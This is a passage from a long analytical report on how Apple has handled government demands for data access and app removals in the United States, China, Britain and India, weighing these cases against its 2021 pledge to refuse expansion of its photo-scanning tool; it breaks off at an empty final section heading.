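The ruling did not bind other courts, as Techdirt's *Judge In Different Apple Case* (2016) pointed out, but it raised the possibility of conflicting appeal decisions that might bring the question to the Supreme Court. That did not happen. The government asked a district judge to overturn the ruling but withdrew the request in April, after someone gave investigators Feng's passcode.

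### How the San Bernardino case ended

On 21 March, the day before a scheduled hearing, the government told Judge Pym that an outside party might be able to open Farook's phone. On 28 March it reported that the FBI had opened the phone and no longer needed Apple's help, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018). The phone held only information about work and nothing about the plot.

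The inspector general opened the inquiry after Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, worried that staff had kept quiet about what they could do and had let her and FBI Director James Comey mislead Congress. The report cleared the staff of that. Comey's testimony and the prosecutors' first court filing were accurate because the FBI could not open the phone at the time.

But the FBI had not looked very hard for an alternative. The unit with the best contacts among outside vendors began asking them for help only the night before the government filed its application, and one vendor was already almost 90 percent finished (MacRumors, 2018). Once the FBI asked that vendor to hurry, the method was ready by 16 March, according to the inspector general (Fortune, 2018). Another unit's chief was frustrated that the case against Apple could no longer go ahead. Hess said that the bureau had seen Farook's phone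 as "the poster child case" for its wider campaign (*Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed*, Los Angeles Times, 2018). This supports Apple's claim that the FBI wanted a precedent as well as the contents of one phone.

No appeal court ever decided whether the All Writs Act can force a company to write software that defeats its own security. Apple publicly refused a court order to write such software, and it deserves credit for that. But the order was under challenge the whole time it stood, so nobody learned whether Apple would have obeyed if it had lost.

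### Pensacola and the data in iCloud

Apple never refused to hand over data it could already read. In the San Bernardino case, it gave the FBI Farook's iCloud backups, the latest from 19 October 2015. Investigators hoped the phone would make a newer backup if they connected it to a familiar network, but the county, working with the FBI, had already reset Farook's iCloud password, which prevented this.

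The same division between phone and cloud appeared after a Saudi air force trainee killed three sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, in December 2019. Attorney General William Barr complained that Apple had given no substantive help in opening the gunman's two iPhones. Apple replied that it had answered each request promptly and supplied many gigabytes of data, including iCloud backups. President Trump joined Barr in pressing companies to build backdoors into encrypted devices, according to *The Week in Internet News* (Gross, 2020). The government did not seek a court order like the one in San Bernardino, and in May 2020 the FBI announced that it had opened the phones without Apple's help.

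Locking an iPhone protected its contents less than Apple's advertising suggested, because an iCloud backup copies much of what is on a phone, often including its messages, and Apple held a key to the backup. Reuters reported that in the first half of 2019 American authorities obtained backups or other iCloud content in 1,568 cases, covering about 6,000 accounts.

### The encrypted backups that Apple dropped

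Apple had planned to give up that key. *Apple dropped plan for encrypting backups after FBI complained* (2020), a January 2020 Reuters story carried by The Star, cited six sources who said that Apple had told the FBI more than two years earlier that it would offer end-to-end encryption for phone data in iCloud. Apple would then have been unable to give the authorities readable backups, even under a court order. FBI officials objected privately that this would deny them their most effective source of evidence against suspects with iPhones, and by the following year Apple had dropped the plan.

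The timing suggests that the FBI's objection mattered, but it doesn't prove it. *Apple Abandoned Plans for Encrypted iCloud Backup after FBI Complained* (Schneier, 2020) reproduces Reuters' statement that it could not determine exactly why Apple changed course. MacSurfer's summary includes the line "Legal killed it, for reasons you can imagine." There was also an innocent explanation, as Cook had said that Apple kept a key because some users lose or forget theirs and then expect Apple to help them.

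If the FBI's objection did persuade Apple to drop the feature, that concession was more useful to the government than the San Bernardino software would have been, because it covered every customer who used iCloud backups. It also did almost no harm to Apple's reputation for about two years, since customers could not notice the loss of a feature that Apple had never announced, and no judge had to approve the FBI's request.

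Apple eventually released the feature as Advanced Data Protection, which it announced on 7 December 2022 and launched in the United States that month. The setting raised the number of iCloud data categories with end-to-end encryption from 14 to 23, with backups, photos and notes among the additions. Mail, contacts and calendars were excluded because they have to work with other companies' systems. In case customers lost their keys, Apple required them to set up a recovery key or name a trusted contact before turning the setting on.

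The FBI said it was deeply concerned and asked for "lawful access by design". Apple introduced the setting anyway, so the FBI's earlier objection had at most delayed it. But the setting is off by default, so Apple still holds a key to the backups of customers who have not turned it on. Apple can also withdraw the setting, as it later did in Britain.

### ICEBlock

Apple also controls which apps people can install, because in the United States an ordinary iPhone owner can get them only from its App Store. The store is in effect a list of permitted software that Apple can change at any time. It is the closest parallel in Apple's American record to the list in its 2021 photo scanner.

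The ICEBlock app let people mark on a map where they had seen agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Apple approved it in April 2025, according to a February letter to the Justice Department from Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee. The app became widely known in June and had more than a million users. On 24 September a gunman attacked an ICE office in Dallas and killed two detainees.

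On 2 October Attorney General Pam Bondi said that her department had contacted Apple that day, "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and that Apple had done so (Fox Business, *Apple takes down ICE tracking apps after pressure from Bondi DOJ*). People who already had the app could keep it, but nobody else could download it. Apple soon removed several similar apps. A Reuters story on GDN Online called this a rare case of Apple taking down apps at the demand of the US federal government.

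Apple's email to the developer, Joshua Aaron, cited information from law enforcement and said the app gave out officers' locations, which people could use "to harm such officers individually or as a group" (quoted in Police1). In July 2026 Apple wrote to Raskin that safety concerns after the Dallas shooting, including some the administration had raised, had prompted the removals (Sellers, 2026, *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety*).

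The danger to officers was real. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Apple that the Dallas gunman had used ICEBlock to track agents before the attack. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, had claimed only that the man had researched apps of this kind. The safety argument also fits some of the removed apps better than others. It fits Eyes Up less well because the app collected videos of agents' conduct for use as evidence, and videos of past arrests do not help anyone ambush an officer.

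In a June letter to Apple, Raskin (2026) argued that the company had given in to political pressure. He wrote that no court had ordered the removals and that Apple kept other apps, such as Waze, in which drivers report police sightings. Developers learned that they had broken a rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited" content, terms that fit a map poorly. Raskin opposes the administration, but these points don't depend on his politics. According to *Apple faces renewed scrutiny over removal of ICEBlock from the App Store* (Mendes, 2026), he was not satisfied by Apple's explanation and sent further questions in September.

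The developers sued the government rather than Apple. Aaron filed his case in December 2025. The maker of Eyes Up and the organiser of a Facebook group followed in February 2026 with help from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group that describes the case in *Rosado et al v Bondi et al*. In the second case, a federal judge found that the officials had probably violated the First Amendment by coercing the companies. The U.S. District Court (2026) issued a preliminary injunction on 5 May and told the officials to notify Apple of it. The government settled in November, as AppleInsider reported in *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026). Apple was not a defendant, so the injunction did not require it to restore anything.

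### A formal order and an informal request

In 2016 Apple resisted a court order for six weeks, but in 2025 it complied within hours with a government request that had no legal force. This is the opposite of what one would expect if legal risk had determined Apple's responses.

Part of the explanation is procedural. The 2016 order came from a judge, set a deadline for objections and was on the public record, so Apple could fight it without openly defying the state. Bondi's request gave Apple nothing to appeal. Apple could have refused, and the Supreme Court had confirmed in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. But Apple would have had to justify the refusal by itself, a week after a deadly shooting, to an administration that could hurt it in other ways. In May 2025 Trump had threatened a 25 percent tariff on iPhones made abroad. It is not publicly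 known whether the threat influenced Apple's decision.

The technical difference was at least as important. To help the FBI in 2016, Apple would have had to assign engineers to build a tool it considered dangerous, and it could argue this in court. To remove ICEBlock, it only had to use a power it already exercised over apps every day. In most of the American record, Apple resisted building new ways into its products but used its existing capabilities when the government asked. The main exception is the case of the iOS 7 phone in New York, in which Apple objected only after a judge asked whether it wanted to.

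Publicity did not prevent the ICEBlock removal either. Apple could not have expected to keep it secret, since the developer was free to talk and Bondi announced it. But Americans were divided over ICE, so Apple had less reason to fear that customers would punish it.

If Apple had released its 2021 scanner, a government request to expand the list of images it searched for would have resembled the ICEBlock request more than the San Bernardino order. But Apple would have had stronger reasons to refuse than it had in 2025, because it had explicitly promised to refuse such requests and the scanner would have searched private photo libraries.

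## What Apple conceded in China

Apple has never publicly fought a Chinese order the way it fought the FBI in 2016. It sells and manufactures in China, and since 2017 it has removed apps, moved customers' data and changed the iPhone's software in ways that suited the Chinese government. Critics of Apple's 2021 promise not to widen its list of abuse images could point to this record. Some of the concessions followed a published law, while others followed a newspaper attack or came with no mention of the government. Some are also more relevant to the promise than others.

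### VPN apps, 2017

A virtual private network (VPN) carries a user's internet traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere. People in China use VPNs to reach websites that the government blocks. MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple Why VPN Apps Were Removed* (2017) explained that new regulations in 2017 required VPN apps to have government authorisation. That July, Apple told VPN companies that it was removing their apps from its Chinese store. ExpressVPN published the notice Apple sent it, according to Global Voices' *Apple Removes Apps Offering Virtual Private Networks from Its China Store* (2017).

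Apple told two US senators, Patrick Leahy and Ted Cruz, that it had removed 674 VPN apps that year. GreatFire's *About those 674 apps that Apple censored in China* praised the company for disclosing the number but condemned the removals. According to 9to5Mac, Tim Cook said he would rather not have removed the apps but had to comply.

The demand applied to the App Store rather than the phone itself. But iPhone owners in China, like Americans, can get apps only from Apple's store, so the removals largely enforced the ban. They are strong evidence that Apple will obey a clear Chinese law it dislikes, even when its compliance is public. They are weaker evidence about photo scanning, because removing an app takes a tool away from people without searching their files.

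### iCloud moves to Guizhou, 2018

In 2014, Apple began storing some Chinese customers' data in China, on servers belonging to China Telecom, a state-owned operator. Fortune (2014) reported that Apple encrypted the data and said China Telecom could not read it. Apple kept the encryption keys abroad at the time.

China's Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017, required companies to keep personal data from China inside the country, and related rules allowed only Chinese companies to operate cloud services there. Apple said in a public statement that it had argued against applying these laws to iCloud and had failed (MacRumors, 2018). In January 2018 it announced that Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a state-owned company in the south-western province of Guizhou, would run iCloud for customers with mainland accounts from 28 February. The two companies were investing $1 billion in a data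 centre in Guizhou, according to Caixin Global's *Apple Hands Off China iCloud Data Operations* (2018).

#### Who holds the data

Under Apple's *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions*, mainland customers have their contract with GCBD, which provides the service and stores their photos, backups and other content on its own servers or those of other companies. Apple supports the service. MacRumors (2018) reported that in July 2018 GCBD moved the data to servers run by the cloud business of China Telecom, a second state-owned company.

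In May 2021 the *New York Times* published an investigation of the arrangement, based on internal Apple documents and interviews with current and former employees. *Apple's unholy compromises in China* (Hackett, 2021) summarised its findings that Chinese state employees handled the servers and that a change in the user agreement had given GCBD legal ownership of the customers' data.

#### Where the keys are

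Encryption protects stored data only from people who cannot use the keys. Before Apple moved Chinese users' iCloud data to China, the cryptographer Matthew Green asked who would hold the keys, in Cryptography Engineering's *Apple in China* (2018). Apple wanted to keep them in the United States, and Chinese officials wanted them in China. Apple agreed to store them in China, which surprised two of its executives who had worked on the negotiations, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Security Compromises in China Outlined in New Report* (2021).

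Cloud companies usually keep such keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant computers that use a key on request without releasing it. Apple normally bought modules from the French company Thales, but China would not certify them, so Apple built its own from an older version of iOS and inexpensive Apple TV hardware. Hackett wondered whether Chinese officials had found the French modules too weak, too strong or too foreign, and said the *Times* leaned towards too strong. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge who reviewed the documents for the newspaper, was convinced that the Chinese could break into the servers.

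Apple replied that it had "never compromised" the security of its users or their data in China or anywhere else. It said it still controlled the keys and that its Chinese data centres had its latest and most sophisticated protections. Apple's staff may decide which requests the modules that hold the keys answer, but the modules are in buildings where the Chinese police can walk in and take them. Whether the police could then extract the keys depends on how well Apple built the hardware, and no outsider has published a test of it.

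#### How Apple dealt with American law

The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally bars American providers from giving an account's contents to a foreign government that asks for them directly. Except in an emergency, foreign police must use a legal-assistance treaty or a special agreement with the United States. Apple's Chinese-language guidelines for police outside the United States still apply this rule to requests to Apple Inc.

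For mainland iCloud accounts, however, the same guidelines direct police to GCBD, a Chinese company subject to Chinese law, which has had its own email address for such requests since the handover. Customers have also agreed that GCBD may have access to their stored data and may disclose it where the law allows. The *Times* called this arrangement "a legal shield from American law", since it let Chinese authorities obtain data without asking an American company to break an American statute.

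Amnesty International's *When Profits Threaten Privacy* (2018) argued that GCBD would have few legal ways to refuse. The Cybersecurity Law obliges network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security. GCBD would still need the keys to read anything, and it is not publicly known whether GCBD can use them without Apple's help.

After the law passed, Apple gave the Chinese government the contents of iCloud accounts in nine cases and challenged three requests, according to the *Times* figures in The Hacker News (2021). The number of accounts involved in the nine cases is unknown. There is no public evidence that the government has used the encryption keys to take data without going through Apple, but because it controls the data center, it could probably do so without leaving much evidence for outsiders to find.

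#### What customers can still protect

Customers in mainland China can turn on Advanced Data Protection. When Apple announced the setting in December 2022, its software chief, Craig Federighi, said it would come to China. iMore's *iCloud's new end-to-end encryption feature is coming to China* reported this with some doubt that Apple would follow through. Apple did, and the current terms for mainland customers describe the setting. A separate Apple notice lists Britain as the only place where it is unavailable.

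With the setting on, neither Apple nor GCBD can read a customer's backups, photos or notes, and seizing the modules in Guizhou would not help the police read them. This is the best evidence from China in Apple's favour, because Apple introduced a protection there that makes it impossible to meet a later demand for those files. But customers have to turn the setting on. The terms also normally require 30 days' notice of a harmful change to the service, but not when the change results from government action.

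To comply with Chinese law, Apple helped to pay for a data centre in Guizhou, designed special hardware and rewrote its contracts. This doesn't fit its American record, which suggested that it resists building new things for a government but readily uses powers it already has. Apple went this far to avoid withdrawing a service, so it is harder to believe that it would have withdrawn the photo scanner, or left China, rather than scan for one more category of image.

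### A map and a flag, 2019

During the 2019 Hong Kong protests, the app HKmap.live let people mark police positions on a shared map. The Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* accused Apple of "assisting rioters", and Apple removed the app from its Hong Kong store in October (Udemans, 2020). Apple said that people had used the map to ambush officers and that the app broke local law. It made a similar argument about officers' safety when it removed ICEBlock in the United States six years later.

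Unlike the removal of the VPN apps, this one followed no published order that Apple could cite, so it is better evidence of how Apple responds to informal pressure. Apple's safety concern may have been genuine, because the protests had turned violent. But Apple had approved the app only days before the newspaper attacked it, and the timing makes it hard to believe that the attack had no effect.

Apple also made a smaller change on the phone itself during the same period. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and objects to displays of its flag. iPhones check their region before showing the emoji keyboard, and those in mainland China omit the Taiwanese flag. In 2019 Apple extended the omission to Hong Kong. Daring Fireball's *‘Everyone’ AirDrop Is Now Limited to Just 10 Minutes for iPhone Users* (2022), a post on Apple commentator John Gruber's blog, complained that Apple had never explained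 it. No law or order requiring the omission is public.

Hiding the flag emoji harms almost no one, but it is a device-level control with a political purpose, and Apple extended it from one territory to another without announcing that it would. It also weakens Apple's 2021 assurance that a single worldwide operating system would keep any country from having its own list of images, because it shows that the same operating system can behave differently in different regions. Apple already knew how to write a region check, although it would have had to add one to its scanner, and researchers might have found it in the code.

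### Ten minutes of AirDrop, 2022

AirDrop sends files directly between nearby Apple devices over Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. The files never cross the internet, so the firewall cannot block them. Feng wrote in *Apple restricts AirDrop feature for China users in latest iOS update* that Hong Kong activists used it in 2019 to invite strangers to protests. Protesters on the mainland later used it to share political literature, particularly on university campuses, according to Quartz.

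iPhone users could previously set AirDrop to accept files from everyone indefinitely. In early November 2022, Apple's iOS 16.1.1 update limited this setting to ten minutes, after which the phone went back to accepting files only from contacts. BGR's *iOS 16.1.1 limits popular AirDrop feature used during protests in China* (2022), citing Bloomberg, reported that the limit applied at first only to iPhones sold in mainland China. Someone who wanted to send leaflets to strangers on a train could now reach only the few who had turned the setting on in the last ten minutes.

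Apple said it wanted to reduce unwanted file sharing, and strangers have indeed used AirDrop to send people obscene pictures. Apple also planned to make the limit standard worldwide, and did so in December. But it introduced the change in China first, without announcing it, and didn't answer Quartz's questions about why. Daring Fireball thought it obvious that the Communist Party was behind the change. No order has come to light, so that is an inference from when and where Apple introduced the limit.

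If the inference is right, the AirDrop change is the closest parallel in China to what critics of the photo scanner feared. Apple used a routine update to change how phones behaved in one country, and its customers learned about it from the press. The parallel is incomplete because the update restricted what people could receive but did not inspect or report anything. Because Apple's motive is uncertain, this case also deserves less weight than Guizhou, where Apple itself said it was acting because of the law.

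### Messaging apps and AI, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, ordered Apple to remove Meta's WhatsApp and Threads from the Chinese App Store. Apple complied and said that the regulator had cited national security. Signal and Telegram were also removed, according to consultants quoted by Fortune (2024). China's firewall already blocked these services, so most people in China needed a VPN to use them. WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, and their removal left new iPhone owners with fewer private ways to talk to people abroad.

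In February 2026 Apple removed Bitchat from its App Store in China. The app, by the Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, passes encrypted messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth and, like AirDrop, needs no internet connection. 9to5Mac noted that downloads had reportedly risen during protests and shutdowns in countries such as Uganda, Iran and Nepal. According to MacTech (2026), the Chinese regulator relied on a rule that requires a security assessment for services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. Apple also blocked the test version, which developers distribute outside the regular store listings. The removal became public only in April, when Dorsey posted Apple's notice, according to Finance Magnates' *Apple Removes Dorsey’s Bitchat in China Citing "Social Mobilization Rules"*.

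Apple has also made it easier to check apps before they reach customers, and a regulator that can block an app at that stage has less need to demand its removal later. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Apple added a page to its developer website where companies can file compliance declarations for generative AI apps they want to offer in mainland China.

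### What Apple's figures count

Apple first published the number of apps it removes at governments' request in a report on the second half of 2018. In those six months China asked Apple to remove 626 apps and Apple removed 526, according to MacRumors (2019). In the first half of 2019 it removed 194 at China's request, which Udemans put at 90 percent of such removals worldwide. In 2024 it removed 1,307 for China, again the most for any country, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025).

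Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 2,045 app removals, of which 1,213 were for Russia, 335 for Vietnam and 196 for China. China's total was much lower than in 2024, but this does not show that it demanded fewer removals of news, messaging or VPN apps. According to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*, 1,131 of the Chinese removals in 2024 concerned games without a licence. Only 176 had some other reason, which is slightly fewer than the total for 2025. A count of removals also doesn't reflect how widely used each app was, so WhatsApp counts the same as an obscure puzzle game.

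The takedown counts leave out apps that Apple rejects on its own initiative. The 2025 report separately counts about 2.1 million rejected submissions worldwide, but it sorts them by the section of Apple's guidelines they broke, so readers can't tell how many Apple rejected to avoid annoying a government. According to the *Times* investigation, managers blocked apps that they thought might annoy the authorities, and tens of thousands of apps had disappeared from the Chinese store over several years. *Data from Apple’s Chinese customers held by state-owned company* (Pollack and Kern, 2021) reports that an employee in California lost his job after he approved an app from Guo Wengui, an exiled billionaire who had accused party officials of corruption. The employee sued, and Apple denied that it dismissed him over the app. Most of the missing apps were probably unlicensed games, which made up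 90 percent of a purge of more than 30,000 apps in August 2020. Still, if reviewers learn to anticipate what Beijing wants, Apple may receive few formal demands because it already complies.

### Why Beijing has such a strong hold on Apple

Pollack and Kern reported that Greater China, in which Apple includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, brought in more than $40 billion in fiscal 2020, or almost 15 percent of Apple's sales. In fiscal 2025 it brought in about $64 billion, still roughly 15 percent. Few companies would give up that much revenue over a principle, and Apple's shareholders would probably object if it tried.

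Manufacturing makes Apple more dependent on China. Much of its supply chain is there, although it has moved some iPhone assembly to India. If Apple stopped selling in China, it would lose about 15 percent of its sales and still need Chinese factories to make many of the products it sells elsewhere. Officials could put pressure on Apple by delaying exports, inspecting plants or discouraging suppliers, without banning the iPhone. To leave China on its own terms, Apple would first have to move its manufacturing, which takes years.

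China also benefits from Apple's presence. Chinese developers' billings and sales through Apple's App Store system reached 4 trillion yuan (about $597 billion) in 2025, twice as much as in 2020, according to a study reported in the state-run China Daily's *Chinese developers boost Apple App Store* (2026). This business and the jobs in Apple's supply chain suggest that Beijing would hurt its own economy by expelling the company. That gives Apple some room to bargain, and may help explain why it could offer Advanced Data Protection. But the government has seldom needed to threaten expulsion in public, and it can put pressure on other American vendors too, as it did in 2025 when it summoned Nvidia over the security of its chips.

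### Apple's defence and its critics

Apple's usual defence is that it has to follow the law wherever it operates. Its 2025 transparency report says it removes an app only where the government making the demand has jurisdiction. Apple told the *Times* that such decisions were "not always easy" and that it might disagree with the laws behind them.

Apple also argues that staying in China is better for its customers than leaving. When it handed over iCloud in 2018, it said that ending the service there would have reduced users' privacy and security. In reply to the senators' questions about VPNs, it said that its presence promoted openness and that it could best advance fundamental rights "by being engaged", in a statement that VyprVPN reproduced. This argument has some merit, because if Apple left, its customers would mostly buy phones from Chinese companies, over which Beijing has even more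 power. They would lose the iPhone's passcode protection and the option to encrypt their backups with keys only they hold.

GreatFire answered that Apple had argued for engagement since entering the Chinese market in 2008, while access to information there had worsened. Nicholas Bequelin of Amnesty International called Apple "a cog in the censorship machine", as quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review. These critics are right that Apple's presence has not made the government more liberal. That does not prove that its customers would be better off without it, since censorship might have tightened at least as much if Apple had left. But Apple's defence has no obvious limit. Each concession is small compared with the harm of leaving, so the same reasoning can justify the next one, and Apple has not said publicly what demand would make it leave.

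Daring Fireball was more sympathetic, arguing that Apple could comply or leave but could not defy the government for long. That is a fair description of Apple's position, and it makes a pledge to refuse less reliable. In 2021 Apple promised to refuse government demands, but its policy in China is to obey those that have the force of law.

### From these concessions to the photo scanner

No public evidence shows that Apple built a photo-scanning tool for China or that Beijing asked for one. None of Apple's known concessions made iPhones search their owners' files. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that Apple has already done for China what it promised not to do with its scanner.

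The absence of a scanner is only mildly reassuring, however, because Beijing had little reason to demand one. The photos of most mainland iCloud customers are already on state-owned servers, and the keys are also in China. The police can ask GCBD for a suspect's photos, and Chinese social media companies censor what people post. Beijing would have more reason to demand scanning on the phone if many customers turned on Advanced Data Protection and officials could no longer get their photos any other way.

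Apple could have kept its promise in China by never switching the scanner on there, which would have hurt its business much less than withdrawing iCloud. If China had passed a law requiring the scanner, Apple would have lost that option, and its conduct over VPNs and iCloud suggests that it would have complied. Those two cases deserve the most weight because in both Apple opposed or regretted a law and obeyed it anyway. The HKmap.live case suggests that Apple may give way even before it receives a formal order. The AirDrop and flag cases mainly show that Apple can make an iPhone behave differently in one country.

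Apple's 2021 promise to refuse government demands covered only Apple. If Apple had brought the scanner to mainland China, photos and their safety vouchers would have gone, under the Guizhou arrangement, to servers run by GCBD, which had made no such promise and which Chinese law requires to assist the police.

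## Orders from Britain and India since 2025

Since early 2025 Apple has twice taken the British government to a tribunal over access to customers' iCloud data, something it has never publicly done in China. It also reportedly refused an Indian order to put a government app on every new iPhone, and India dropped the order within days. Both countries are host states for Apple, but British law forbids a company to reveal that it has received such an order, while the Indian order reached the press in three days.

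### How a technical capability notice works

A technical capability notice obliges a company to keep or build the means of carrying out warrants. The police or an intelligence agency still needs a warrant to get a customer's data in readable form. Under *Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 253* (2016), a minister, in practice the Home Secretary, may give a notice if she considers it necessary and proportionate and a Judicial Commissioner, one of the judges who oversee surveillance, approves. The notice may oblige a company to remove encryption it has applied, and may require a foreign company to act outside Britain.

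The minister must first consult the company and consider the cost, the number of users and whether compliance is technically feasible. Once the company has the notice, *Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 255* (2016) requires it to comply. Neither the company nor anyone who works for it may disclose the notice's existence or contents without the minister's permission. The minister can ask a court to enforce both duties, in many cases even against companies abroad. A notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it with a commissioner's approval.

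A company that objects can send the notice back for review and need not comply with the disputed part during the review. A board of technical advisers examines the technical requirements and the cost, and a Judicial Commissioner considers whether the notice is proportionate. The minister can then confirm or change the notice only if the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the chief overseer, agrees. *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board)* (2025) allows 180 days for a review, or longer if the company, the minister and a commissioner all agree.

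During the review, the company may not change the service in any way that would reduce its ability to help with warrants. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (2024) introduced this rule, which is now in *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the 2016 Act. Without it, a company could use the six months to introduce encryption for which only its customers hold the keys, and then truthfully say it could not comply. A vendor that wants to protect itself by making compliance impossible must now do so before it receives a notice.

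Under the bar, a company can withdraw a protection during a review, because that makes warrants easier to carry out, but it might not be free to withdraw a control. Suppose Apple had launched its 2021 photo scanner in Britain and then received a notice to widen the list of images. If the scanner's matches were helping police to carry out warrants, the bar could have stopped Apple from switching the scanner off until the review was over.

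The 2024 amendments also created notification notices, which can be given to companies that have previously helped with warrants. A company that receives one must tell the minister in advance, again in secret, about specified changes to its services. These can include closing a service or changing it in a way that affects the company's ability to supply the content of messages. Repairs to faulty software are exempt, as are changes by companies with 10,000 users or fewer. The minister cannot veto a change under this power, but she gains time to issue a technical capability notice before it happens. In its response to a consultation on the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, the government described the danger as multinational companies introducing technology that "precludes lawful access to data".

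It is doubtful whether the bar on changes already applied when Apple received its first notice. The bar did not take effect as soon as the 2024 Act passed, and the regulations that set the length of a review came into force only on 6 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board)*.

### Apple withdraws Advanced Data Protection

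On 7 February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had ordered Apple to change how iCloud handles data. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* summarises the report as saying that the government wanted to be able to obtain any user's stored data, anywhere in the world, even if the user had turned on Advanced Data Protection. Apple did not hold the keys to those users' backups and photos, so it could not have decrypted them in response to a warrant.

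Later that month Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. Apple said the change affected ten categories of data, including backups, photos, notes and voice memos. Passwords, health data, iMessage and FaceTime remained end-to-end encrypted. Apple could not switch the setting off for existing users, so it said it would give them time to do so themselves if they wanted to keep their iCloud accounts. It had still not announced a deadline in November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), so existing users could apparently still use the setting 21 months later.

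Apple wrote that it was "deeply disappointed" and that it had never built a back door or master key and never would. SecurityWeek observed that Apple did not explicitly say why it was withdrawing the setting. Privacy International notes that Apple had earlier said it would rather withdraw services from Britain than obey orders to reduce its users' security. Apple instead withdrew the protection and kept selling iPhones and iCloud storage there.

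### American pressure and a narrower notice

Apple also challenged the notice in March 2025 at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the only British court that can hear certain national security cases. By then the US government was objecting too. Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence at the time, had ordered a legal review and spoken of a "grave concern", and President Trump had compared the demand to something one hears about with China. Martin (2026) noted in *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* that a demand for Americans' data would appear to contradict an agreement under which neither country may intentionally target the other's citizens.

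In July 2025 the *Financial Times* quoted an official in Britain's technology department who expected the Home Office to back down because the US vice-president was so annoyed. On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to Americans' data. But on 1 October the newspaper reported that the Home Office had issued another notice in September, this time covering only British users. Two senior British figures told the paper that Washington was no longer pressing them to rescind the order. Privacy International points out that outsiders do not know whether "British users" means citizens, residents or anyone in the country.

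That month the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed. Apple filed a new claim in July 2026. Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*, which summarises the *Financial Times*, describes it as a challenge to the notice about British users.

These accounts rest largely on unnamed officials, because the British government has published neither notice. If they are right, American pressure achieved more in six months than Apple's lawsuit did. But the US government was mainly protecting Americans. Apple lost its most powerful ally once the demand no longer covered them, and no comparable ally had ever defended its British customers. The US government had also wanted access to encrypted iPhones and backups itself, so a vendor can hardly count on its home government's help when it makes a promise to customers everywhere.

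### What the tribunal decided in November 2026

The Home Office neither confirms nor denies that it has given any company a notice. If it issued denials for companies that had no notice, its silence about the others would reveal that they had one. At first it wanted even the existence of Apple's case kept secret, but the tribunal refused and in April 2025 revealed the parties and the power in dispute.

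On 19 November 2026 the tribunal's three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), went further and confirmed that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice. They were deciding two claims together, one from Apple and the other from two individuals and the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty. The judgment, [2026] UKIPTrib 9, concerns secrecy and does not decide whether the notice is lawful.

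The government argued that confirming the notice would damage national security. The judges held that it had not shown this, chiefly because it had departed from its own policy. According to *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), they inferred that ministers, senior officials or their advisers had authorised briefings to *The Times* and the *Financial Times*. The Home Office replied that its leak investigations had found no source, but gave the tribunal no details of them. It had also let Apple brief American officials. *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), an account from a barristers' chambers with members on both sides, reports the conclusion that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about the notice.

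The judges accepted part of the government's case, agreeing that publishing all the evidence and the notice's technical details would harm national security. They will decide later which details the parties may disclose. The hearing on whether the notice is lawful should take place in the first half of 2027.

Apple is challenging the notice on five grounds. The tribunal can hear two entirely in public: whether the power covers interception outside Britain, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. Apple also argues that the government did not consult it properly and that the notice interferes disproportionately with human rights, according to KBY Technologies' *Tribunal Rules Apple Notice Cannot Stay Secret* (2026). If Apple wins on the security ground, vendors could offer encryption in Britain with much less fear of a secret order against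 it. A win on consultation alone would leave the Home Office free to consult again and reissue the notice.

### The case for the notice

After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that Apple had lawfully helped the police and intelligence agencies for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson argued that a judge should be able to authorise a search of a suspect's online data, just as a judge can for a suspect's home, parcels or car. The government also said that matters of public safety should be decided by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".

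This argument has considerable merit. Before Apple brought Advanced Data Protection to Britain, it held a key to every British customer's iCloud backups, and it still does for customers who have not turned the setting on. A notice that only preserved this access would give the police no new access. A warrant is also a real safeguard. Investigators of child abuse or terrorism can lose evidence that they would have had a few years earlier. Martin adds that Advanced Data Protection makes it impossible to look for illegal images on Apple's servers, so any search would have to happen on the user's device. Apple proposed searching on devices in 2021 and then abandoned the plan.

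However, a thief or a dishonest employee might also use a key that Apple keeps for the police. Apple cited the growing number of data breaches when it withdrew the setting. Privacy International argues that a weakness created for one group of users endangers others, and that success in Britain would encourage other states to make similar demands. The case for the notice also depends on its scope. Asking Apple to keep keys it already had for British customers is a limited request, but the first notice reportedly applied worldwide, and British voters and judges cannot claim to represent customers in Brazil or Canada.

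### Whether Apple complied

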